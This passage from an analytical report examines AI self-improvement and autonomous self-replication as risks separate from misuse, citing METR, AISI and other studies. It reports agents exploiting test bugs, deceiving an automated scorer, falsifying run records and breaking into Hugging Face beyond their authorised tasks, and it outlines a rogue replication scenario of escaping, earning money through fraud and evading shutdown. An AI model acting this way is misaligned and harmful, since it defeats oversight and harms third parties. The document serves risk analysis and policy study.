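The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method in that reanalysis. So the trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger humans, which could also change the trend.

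Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with its standard scaffold. Its horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those runs, and METR considers neither figure reliable. METR's staff could read through the runs and debate which successes were real. A hobbyist who wakes up to a better score would have to do the same, and I suspect few would.

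In November, METR released a new version with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise in a year. Longer tasks only postpone the measurement problem, because at this pace models will soon outgrow them too.

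### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models process images poorly. It also reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

For recursive self-improvement, the most useful comparison is with research inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research is therefore under four hours, no more than a tenth of the 50% horizon of a working week on METR's tasks. It also depends heavily on the type of work.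 Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% in launching them.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. He is right that there is a gap, but whether it is widening depends on how reliable the agent has to be. If a typical two-to-four-hour task takes three hours and k is 1, OpenAI's figures give a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.6 hours in October. That is a doubling every 4.6 months, slightly slower than METR's trend. But Naam's claim is about tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, and a flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. So reliable work may well have lagged, as Naam says, though four rough percentages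 are too little data to be sure.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

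Poor judgment hinders an agent more in AI research than in self-copying, where the agent can see immediately whether a server has accepted its login or a copy has started.

### What self-copying requires

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. To do this, the system needs a copy of its own weights, money or accounts, computers to run on, and a way to stay on those computers when things break or somebody tries to remove it.

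An agent that runs on an open-weight model already has the first of these. For a closed model, the first is the hardest, since the weights are among the company's best-guarded property. The hobbyist's agent could also skip part of the second if she has given it her bank card. So the same test result means different things for different actors.

AISI tests these abilities separately in RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several of the tasks. In one, the agent has to sign up for a cloud computing account that uses simulated email and text-message checks. In others, it has to move a set of weights to another server under security of varying strength, pass a simple identity check like those banks use, or set up copies across a network and get each copy to do the same. The tests run in controlled environments.

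The best model in the first round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models could already rent servers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running for long. AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating yet, but were improving quickly. It later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

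An agent with a 60% success rate on the separate parts of replication can have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If there are four stages and it passes each with a probability of 0.6, it gets through all four about 13% of the time. If it can retry without penalty, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, however. If a model can't pass a bank's identity check today, it probably can't pass it on the tenth try either. A real bank may also be much stricter than a simulated one.

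### Claims that models have already done it

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that AI had crossed a "red line" by replicating itself. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, a scaffold with access to a computer's command line and told them to make a working copy of themselves. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

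Critics replied that the experiment had left out everything difficult. The weights were already on the machine, the agent had permission to copy them, nobody was trying to stop it, and the researchers had asked for a copy. A short script can copy files and start a program. I think the critics are right about the "red line", but the Fudan work did show that ordinary open-weight models could handle the last technical step on their own. They could fix errors along the way, whereas a script stops at any error its author didn't foresee.

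A 2026 study made the task harder by having models break into servers to copy themselves. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a security expert, O'Reilly, noted that the researchers had planted weaknesses in those servers and that malware has copied itself for decades. As far as he knew, nobody had yet done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested something closer to persistence in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The lab told each agent to keep a service available on a cluster of computers. An automatic process then kept shrinking the service to free up resources. The agent could add more copies of the service in the same place, where the process would remove them again, but it completed the task only if it set up a separate service that the process didn't touch.

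| Model | Started at least one new copy | Set up a separate, lasting service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% |

Of the 21 model variants, 14 never completed the task. Many kept adding copies to the service that was being shrunk. Others did more than the task required. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to run more than three copies in 90% of its trials, and one agent that had already built a stable replacement then built another.

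Liu and colleagues describe the successful runs as an "escape" from a threat to the agent's existence. That reading is generous, because the instructions told the agent to keep a service running despite reductions, and a human administrator might well have done the same thing if given them. The experiment measures competence at running servers more than any drive to survive. It is also dated, because the models in this part came from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The overshooting still matters for an unsupervised agent, since an owner who asked for one reliable service could be billed for a dozen.

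### METR's rogue replication model

Even perfect self-copying would be only a nuisance if the copies stayed few. In 2024, METR described how they could multiply, in what it called the rogue replication threat model. First, a capable agent ends up outside anyone's control because someone publishes or steals its weights, it copies itself out, or someone releases it on purpose. The agent then makes money, legally or through crime, and spends it on computers to run more copies. Those copies earn more money and the population keeps growing, perhaps to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. When authorities try to shut them down, the copies spread across many small, hidden groups of machines. A population of that size could do large-scale harm.

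METR found no decisive barrier at any of these steps. As an example of how agents could make money, it used a common fraud in which criminals trick businesses by email into paying them. Agents that captured 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The weak point of the self-copying scenario is how fast the copies could multiply while people were removing them. Suppose a server good enough to run the model rents for $20 an hour, or $14,400 a month. A copy that earns less than this can't keep its server. A copy that earns twice as much can rent a second server every month, and if each new copy does the same, one copy becomes about a thousand in ten months. If defenders shut down a share s of the copies each month, the population changes by a monthly factor of 2 × (1 − s), so it shrinks only if s is above one half.

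Defenders have some advantages. A large population of copies is easier to notice than a small one, and more fraud means more victims and more investigators. Stopping the crimes may be hard, but the copies also have to pay for computers, and cloud companies can check who their customers are. The agents would also be competing with human criminals, who can use AI too. But the legal market for computing power has so many sellers that it isn't easy to lock down, and agents that steal computing power don't need to buy any.

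Limiting the population is therefore much more realistic than eliminating it. In the small example, shutting down 60% of the copies every month shrinks a thousand of them to about a hundred in ten months, and the last few could remain unnoticed on forgotten machines for years. A hundred copies of a 2025 model could probably do little more damage than a gang of email fraudsters, but a more capable model would need fewer copies to do the same damage.

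### What happened in 2026

No publicly known system has gone through METR's five steps. The closest case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, though it differs from the five-step model. The fullest outside account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

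On 8 July, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and intended each to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across each other. About 1,200 ended up on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They soon worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they tried to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments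 to get information for the group. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

The agents also looked into altering the records of their own runs. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it says they are often unreliable, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

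These agents showed autonomy on two of the three measures. They worked for days and took a much wider range of actions than OpenAI had meant to allow, but they didn't keep themselves going. The group grew because OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July, and the attack wound down after many of the runs ended on the 12th. METR doesn't know why so many ended together. Agents run by an unrestricted actor might not have stopped then.

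OpenAI later used the incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement if it holds up elsewhere, but the result is the developer's own and comes from a test of one known failure.

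AISI also had an incident in 2026, when agents in its test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions. The count doesn't measure how serious the actions were, but the incident suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Headlines about the Hugging Face attack called the agents "rogue AI". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* rejects the word and calls the headlines breathless. There is a good case for that view. "Rogue" suggests that the agents had abandoned their assigned goal, but they were still trying to get the passing score OpenAI had assigned them. The word also draws attention away from OpenAI's decisions to use those models, launch the runs and supply impossible tasks.

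The word "rogue" still partly fits, however. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Most of us would say an employee had gone rogue if he broke into another company to improve his performance review, even though he was pursuing a goal his employer gave him.

"Rogue" is accurate in the sense that the AI acts without permission, but the word is misleading about its motive. METR's replication model depends only on the lack of permission, because a copy that pays for its own computing is a problem whether it is pursuing a strange goal of its own or still trying to finish a coding exercise someone gave it. "Unsanctioned" is an adequate and less dramatic word for the events of July.

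### When self-improvement and autonomy meet

Neither capability implies the other.

| | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Not self-improving** | A chatbot that answers one question at a time | The agents that attacked Hugging Face: days of unsanctioned work, but no better model at the end |
| **Self-improving** | OpenAI's research, where agents help to build the next model and people remain central | The hobbyist's overnight agent, if its changes make it better at finding further changes |

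The bottom right cell has only a small example because nobody has publicly shown a large one. A large example would be a system that pays for its own computers and uses them to build its successor.

Such a system could buy more computing for experiments, and so get past one of the limits on the feedback described earlier. In a company, people decide how many machines the research gets. A replicating agent that turns a profit could add machines by itself, and each improvement might raise the profit. However, the chips that train a large model need very fast connections between them, so scattered rented servers are a poor substitute for a data centre. Unless it got into one, an agent in hiding would probably be limited to improving its scaffold or training a small model further.

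The combination would also make the system harder to fight. Defenders can study a replicating agent with fixed abilities and block its behavior, as they do with ordinary malware. If the agent keeps changing, their findings may no longer apply, and neither may the results of safety tests run before it escaped. A bad change could also spread from one copy to the rest, much as Hyperagents' successors inherited the instruction to skip certificate checks. If hundreds of copies are on machines that nobody has found, there may be no one who can remove the change.

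## How these threats differ from misuse of existing tools

A criminal who writes phishing emails with a chatbot poses a familiar danger. He wants to do harm, the chatbot makes it easier, and the harm mostly ends when the police catch him or the provider bans him. Existing safeguards fit this pattern. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the law punishes people who do harm on purpose.

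People who treat self-improvement and autonomy as separate threats think the pattern breaks down. Their case comes to five premises:

1. The harm needs no ill intent.
2. The harm can continue after the person stops or changes their mind.
3. A system's abilities at the start don't limit its abilities later, so a test of the first system doesn't settle the risk.
4. Filters that refuse harmful requests see only ordinary programming and research.
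5. Success can raise every other danger at once.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post on ways AI could lead to disaster, makes roughly this distinction. It lists catastrophic misuse separately from AI systems that disempower people or cause them mass harm, with the caveat that the two can overlap. AI companies' safety policies make similar distinctions in different words. The distinction could still be drawn in the wrong place, and there is a good objection to each of the premises.

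### Harm that nobody intended

AI agents have already caused harm without their users or developers intending any, at least on a modest scale. The hobbyist who left her agent running overnight only wanted a better score, and OpenAI had no wish to harm Hugging Face when its agents broke in.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's *Artificial Intelligence* reviews an argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems would be likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals. Money, computers and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, so even a system with a harmless goal might have reason to seek them.

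In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) argues that the fear of AIs going rogue contradicts itself. It requires a system general enough to outwit people in the real world, yet too narrow to notice when an order has become absurd. A chess engine can be that narrow because nothing outside the board affects its task, but Archer thinks a general intelligence would question the order. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of how limited the models are, because they carried on with a plan that a person would have reconsidered.

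If that is right, current models are competent enough to break into a company but unable to assess whether they should, which is still a risk when one is left running overnight. The premise requires only harm that no person wanted, not an AI with plans of its own. Archer's objection to the large-scale version is stronger, but it assumes that good judgment comes with general ability, and plenty of very capable people have pursued absurd plans to the end.

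The absence of ill intent doesn't by itself make a threat new, since chemical plants explode and cars crash without anyone wishing it. But when no one intends harm, defences that work by finding people with bad intentions can't prevent it.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises AI companies on reporting the dangers of models they use internally. It separates harm by employees from harm by a model acting on its own, and considers means, motive and opportunity for both. Either an employee or a model could smuggle out a copy of the weights, but the relevant evidence differs. For employees, a company can report on its vetting and its records of security violations. Vetting staff doesn't address the risk from the model itself. For that, the company can report on "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

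### Harm that outlasts the decision

If the hobbyist changes her mind, she can end most autonomous runs by shutting down her machine, so the second premise is false for those runs. It becomes true only once copies are running on machines she doesn't control, and no publicly known AI agent has kept itself running that way outside a laboratory.

The effects of misuse can also persist without the person responsible. A pathogen or computer worm keeps spreading after the police arrest whoever released it, so persistence doesn't distinguish AI autonomy from the worst kinds of misuse.

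Self-improving and autonomous AI could differ from existing tools in its ability to adapt. Ordinary malware stops changing when its author goes to prison or loses interest, but a capable agent could go on rewriting itself. A pathogen also adapts, through mutation, but it can't read a health ministry's plans and respond to them, as such an agent might.

Self-improvement on its own stops when the computers do, but the improved weights and scaffold code remain. If the hobbyist publishes hers and later regrets it, she can't recall the downloads. Delaney and colleagues point out that someone with a stolen copy of a company's model could remove its safety training and use it to automate their own AI research. These risks are serious, but a published bomb recipe can't be recalled either, so the second premise is much stronger for a self-copying agent than for self-improvement.

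### A test that goes out of date

Safety testers measure what a system can do now. Their results stay useful for a fixed model, though better scaffolds and further training can bring out abilities the testers missed. If a system improves itself, the results describe only the abilities it had before it did so.

A system with one eighth of the ability at which it would become dangerous is three doublings away from that point. If its ability doubles every six months, it gets there in a year and a half. If it doubles every six weeks, it takes about four months. Testers know how many doublings are left but not how long each will take, and if the feedback is strong, the doublings get faster.

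Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as requiring a loop that runs without ongoing human correction and in which each round builds on the one before. They also want the system to handle its own evaluation, because fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and human testing doesn't keep up. That may be a sensible way to build such a system, but it makes outside checks harder, because the system would also choose how it is measured.

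The best objection is that self-improvement loops keep stalling. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

Agents also do badly when researchers give them a whole project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the study, mentioned earlier, that gave agents questions from unpublished papers, along with six days and generous budgets. The agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day, responded to criticism by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents'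 papers, although these reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging and may have preferred their own approach.

Salvaggio doubts that progress on problems with checkable answers will carry over to deciding what to try next. He compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the same signal circulates until it turns into noise.

If self-improvement loops stall, an early test is a decent guide to later performance. Testing an open-weight model with the best available scaffolds gives a rough idea of how far the hobbyist's agent can get by editing its own scaffold. So in late 2026 the third premise is weak for one person working alone. It's stronger for a company that can train successors, since METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled even with people in charge. The failed research projects are also evidence about particular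 models, and new models arrive every few months.

### Work that looks ordinary

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, probably gives the clearest account of why filters miss misuse. It describes an attacker who uses AI to target a company's employees. The attacker collects details from social media, picks people who share a lot, writes them personal messages and uses the passwords they reveal. A model asked to help write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harmful plan is in the attacker's own software. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email filters and browsers.

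The example both supports and undermines the fourth premise. It shows why a filter could miss a self-improvement run, but also that misuse such as phishing can look just as ordinary. If phishing gets past the filter too, it is unclear how self-improvement is different.

The two cases look different once somebody has the full context. An investigator who seizes the phisher's computer finds a list of victims and a file of stolen passwords, while the hobbyist's computer holds a coding agent and some test scores, much like those on thousands of other computers. More context doesn't help in the hobbyist's case because there is no hidden crime to reveal. A provider could refuse all help with AI research, but that would turn away universities, software companies and people who work on AI safety.

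Autonomous agents are easier to catch. An agent that runs a small online shop looks harmless, but if it starts guessing passwords or forging identity documents, a filter on its commands could detect that. A hobbyist's agent has no such filter unless she installs one.

That limits how much the fourth premise matters here. Someone who runs an open-weight model has already escaped the provider's filters, so it makes no difference whether those filters would have flagged the work. The premise matters more when someone uses a closed model to build a system that will later run without it, because the provider has a chance to intervene but sees no reason to.

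### Every danger at once

Most dangers from AI are limited to one field. Being good at finding software flaws doesn't make a model good at designing pathogens. But a system that gets better at improving AI could get better at both, along with fraud and anything else that takes skill.

This matters even if the average risk of each danger stays the same. Suppose four dangers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. If they're independent, the chance of two or more disasters is about 0.06%. Now suppose all four depend on a leap in AI that has a 5% chance of happening. After the leap, each disaster has a 20% chance, and without it none happens. Each danger still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of two or more disasters is now about 0.9%, which is 15 times as high. Emergency services that can cope with one disaster at a time would be much more likely to be overwhelmed.

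The objection to the claim that improvement in AI raises every danger is that defenders also get better AI. Hyperdimensional notes that the software flaws a system finds were already there, and that hostile states may already know about them. Companies also use AI to monitor other AI agents and to do safety research. Improvement could then raise some dangers and lower others.

Whether defenders benefit depends on who has the improved system. A company that finds a way to break common encryption can warn the people who use it, while an unrestricted actor can keep the discovery secret. But the secret is of little use unless the actor is ahead of the defenders, and users of open-weight models usually start months behind. The fifth premise therefore fits a state or a thief with the world's best model much better than it fits a hobbyist.

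The leap may not come soon. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He admits he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. If he is right, the dangers could still rise together, but defenders would have more time.

### Self-improvement as an accelerant

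One can accept much of this and still object, more generally, that it doesn't add up to a separate threat. Better AI software hurts nobody until somebody uses it to hack a power grid, build a weapon or run a fraud, and all of those dangers are older than AI that improves itself. On this view, self-improvement only speeds up misuse by making better tools available sooner.

Ball comes close to this view for weak recursion. He writes in Hyperdimensional that it could significantly raise the risks in fields such as cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design, and that each of those risks comes with a matching benefit. The same ability in chemistry might produce a poison or a new material. He doesn't think that justifies banning the use of AI to improve AI. He makes an exception for handing AI companies over to AI, a risk he considers real but relatively narrow.

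The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar argument about biological weapons. A language model might help a terrorist, but so might the internet, and people don't generally call bioterrorism an internet risk. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether the terrorist uses a language model or the internet.

A government that checks orders for synthetic DNA gets some protection against terrorists, whether they use a textbook, a chatbot or a self-improved model. The same effort spent on rules about self-improvement would protect only against those using a self-improved model, so people who worry mostly about weapons have a good reason to prefer the checks.

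But the objection equates familiar harm with misuse. Hacking is a familiar harm, yet nobody misused the agents that hacked Hugging Face. Arson and an unattended campfire can burn down the same houses and require the same fire engines, but catching every arsonist would not prevent campfire accidents. Similarly, an unintended AI disaster could consist entirely of familiar harms, and every measure aimed at people who mean to cause those harms could fail to prevent it.

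The accelerant view also understates the importance of speed. Suppose defenders need L months to adapt to what attackers can do, and attackers' abilities double every T months. By the time the defenders are ready, the attackers are 2^(L/T) times as capable as the ones they prepared for. If L is 6 and T is 12, that factor is about 1.4. If T falls to 3, it is 4. Faster improvement can therefore leave defenders much further behind even if the kind of attack stays the same.

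The objection still holds for most of what users of open-weight models can do today. A criminal with a better coding agent makes an existing problem somewhat worse. The objection weakens as the AI does more of the planning and acting without instructions.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument against this view. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that ability automatically turns into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People can decide how much power AI systems get, and in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will mostly decide sensibly.

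One reason they give is that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and computers did over decades, because organisations have to redesign how they work. Another is that an AI system has to work reliably on less important tasks before a company trusts it with anything important. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep control, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

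Narayanan and Kapoor describe control as something engineers can achieve without a person approving every action, through methods such as audits, automatic cut-offs, and giving a program access only to what it needs. They also doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than people who have AI to help them. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

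If an obscure user's agent escaped and copied itself, they would class this as misalignment, meaning that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They think the main defence is the same as for misuse, which is to make computers hard to hack, so that it matters less whether the hacker is a criminal or a runaway program.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the real risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true answer was either yes or no, and further observations settled it. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now would settle whether it will happen.

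Their critics reject most of this. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that speculative risks can have low priority. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published a year after the essay, makes some of the same points with different evidence.

The more important problem with applying the argument to unrestricted actors is that its account of control describes organisations with customers, regulators and money to lose. The hobbyist doesn't test her agent on smaller jobs first, and she faces no market penalty if it makes mistakes. Careless people can skip the slow process of organisational adoption as easily as attackers can. In a later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede this only for attackers, so they rest their case about misuse on whether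 attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can absorb the damage.

The other half of their argument gets stronger when the actor is unrestricted. Someone who ignores every rule still has to get past a well-defended computer or a bank's fraud checks, and those defences don't depend on anybody's cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been enormously costly, and it has worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes advanced AI as transformative, but still calls the kind of resilience that computer security and fraud checks provide the most neglected part of managing AI's risks.

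Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, makes an exception for self-improvement. He expects people to remain necessary even if AI can do every well-defined task, because somebody has to handle the vague work in between. That bottleneck slows things down, and he thinks it also keeps people in control. In a comment on Anthropic's figures, he writes that "full RSI" can upset this balance. He doesn't think a closed loop of self-improvement is close, but he suggests that it is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing a developer uses. He and Ball agree that AI which improves itself without people would need separate treatment.

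### Four hard cases

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but administrators could fake a "yes", so Morris programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until they slowed or crashed about 6,000 computers, by the usual estimate. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. Morris had meant to get into other people's computers. When an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, it held that prosecutors had to prove that intention, but not that he meant to cause damage.

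The law has dealt with unintended harm from self-copying software for decades, so this kind of autonomy is hardly new. The Morris worm couldn't learn, though. Programmers took it apart within days, and what they found in one copy was true of all the others.

If a criminal released an agent that spread by itself, locked companies' files and demanded payment, that would plainly be misuse, and it would have a precedent. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm did much the same to more than 200,000 computers, until a researcher registered a web address that happened to work as an off switch. An agent could be harder to stop because it might find its off switch and remove it.

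Suppose the criminal makes enough money and wants to retire, but the copies keep going. His greed had made him somewhat predictable, since victims pay only if they expect to get their files back. Now nobody is collecting the money or handing out the keys, and the harm from then on is loss of control rather than misuse. A filter would have caught the original request, if the criminal's model had one.

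A careful lab might automate its AI research while its staff approve the goals, read the logs and can stop everything. Most of the premises still hold for this lab, although it is not an unrestricted actor. Nobody means harm, the successors may be far more capable than the first system, all the work is ordinary research, and success would affect every field. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Delaney and colleagues add that a model with access to the training process could corrupt its successors in ways that build up over time and are hard to detect.

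A lab running a self-improving AI system can switch it off if staff notice the problem and no copy exists outside the lab. An unrestricted actor could run the same process without staff to notice problems. Self-improvement is therefore dangerous whoever runs it, but bad or careless actors remove most of the safeguards.

Some people might help an AI agent escape without meaning any harm. If the agent later causes damage, this isn't misuse, because the person didn't intend the damage. The release isn't loss of control either, because the agent is doing exactly what the person responsible wants. It becomes loss of control only if the agent later does something that person objects to and can't stop. In every other case, someone would want to shut the agent down when things go wrong, but here the only person able to do so has decided not to.

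| Premise | Morris worm | Ransom agent | Careful lab | Deliberate escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no ill intent | Holds for the damage, not for the break-ins | Fails, except for harm after he loses control | Holds | Holds if the person means no harm |
| Continues after the person stops | Holds | Holds | Fails unless a copy gets out | Holds |
| Later abilities exceed the first test | Fails | Fails unless it improves itself | Holds if the research succeeds | Fails unless it improves itself |
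| Looks like ordinary work | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds at first, then depends on what the agent does |
| Raises every danger at once | Fails | Fails | Holds if the research succeeds | Fails unless it improves itself |

The careful lab's system can improve itself, but people can still stop it. In the deliberate escape, people can no longer stop the agent, but it is no more capable than before. In these cases, all five premises could hold only if an escaped agent could also improve itself.

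### A difference of kind or of degree

| | Misuse of an existing tool | Self-improvement | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | A person means to do harm | The person may only want a better system | The person may only want a task done |
| **Duration** | Usually ends when the person stops, though some effects last | Ends when the computers stop, but the improved system remains | Ends with the run, unless the agent can copy itself |
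| **Upper limit of harm** | What the tool can do in that person's hands | Unknown at the start, and depends on the feedback and the hardware | What one agent can do, multiplied by the number of copies and the time they have |
| **Visibility** | Harmful requests, which the person may split into harmless-looking steps | Ordinary programming and research, though a very large run needs a lot of chips and power | Ordinary commands at first, then break-ins, rented servers or victims if it goes wrong |
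| **Where someone can stop it** | At the request, at the purchase of materials or at the target | At the computers doing the work, before anyone copies the result | At the off switch before it spreads, and afterwards at each server, payment or target |

These threats differ in kind from misuse in what causes the harm, because some of them would remain even with perfect safeguards against misuse. If every model refused every request made with bad intentions, and the police caught every criminal in time, the ransom agent would never start. But the hobbyist's overnight run, the careful lab's research and the well-meaning release would still go ahead, because none of them involves the bad intentions or crimes that those safeguards act on.

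Perfect defences at the target, with computers that no one can hack and laboratories that never fill a dangerous order, would stop the criminal and most of what a runaway agent could do. The accelerant objection is therefore correct that the damage differs mostly in degree, but it is wrong about the cause.

The strongest of the five premises is that these threats don't require ill intent, though the same is true of ordinary accidents. The premise of persistence holds for agents that can copy themselves. In principle, early tests don't settle the risk, but the agents researchers have tested so far stall too soon for this to matter much outside a large company. Self-improvement work is hard to filter because it looks like ordinary work, but this is a much smaller problem for autonomy. Success raises every danger at once only if the actor is ahead of the defenders, and few unrestricted actors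 are.

None of these features is unique to AI. Computer worms persist, phishing emails look like marketing, and faster computers have helped criminals. A single system with all five features would be new, and nobody has publicly built one. For now, an unrestricted actor with an open-weight model can mostly cause accidents or make familiar crimes somewhat worse.

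## How company policies and laws classify the two capabilities

The companies that train the most capable models wrote the first detailed rules on self-improvement and autonomy, which apply to their own work. Each company's safety policy names some dangerous capabilities and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company plans stronger safeguards. Those safeguards depend heavily on how the company classifies the capability. A company that treats AI research by AI as a kind of misuse will monitor its customers and secure its model weights, while one that treats it as a kind of autonomy will monitor the model.

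### An early objection to Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version of a document the company first published in September 2023. The first version separated "misuse" from "autonomy and replication" and matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

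An early reader objected that neither category covered people who have no such policy and use a company's model to improve their own systems, but mean no harm. Suppose a small firm asks a chatbot to write its training code and debug its experiments, and so finishes a stronger model a year early. This isn't misuse, because the firm has no bad intentions, and it isn't autonomy or replication, because the chatbot only answered questions. But a careless firm now has a more capable model, and everyone else has had a year less to prepare for it.

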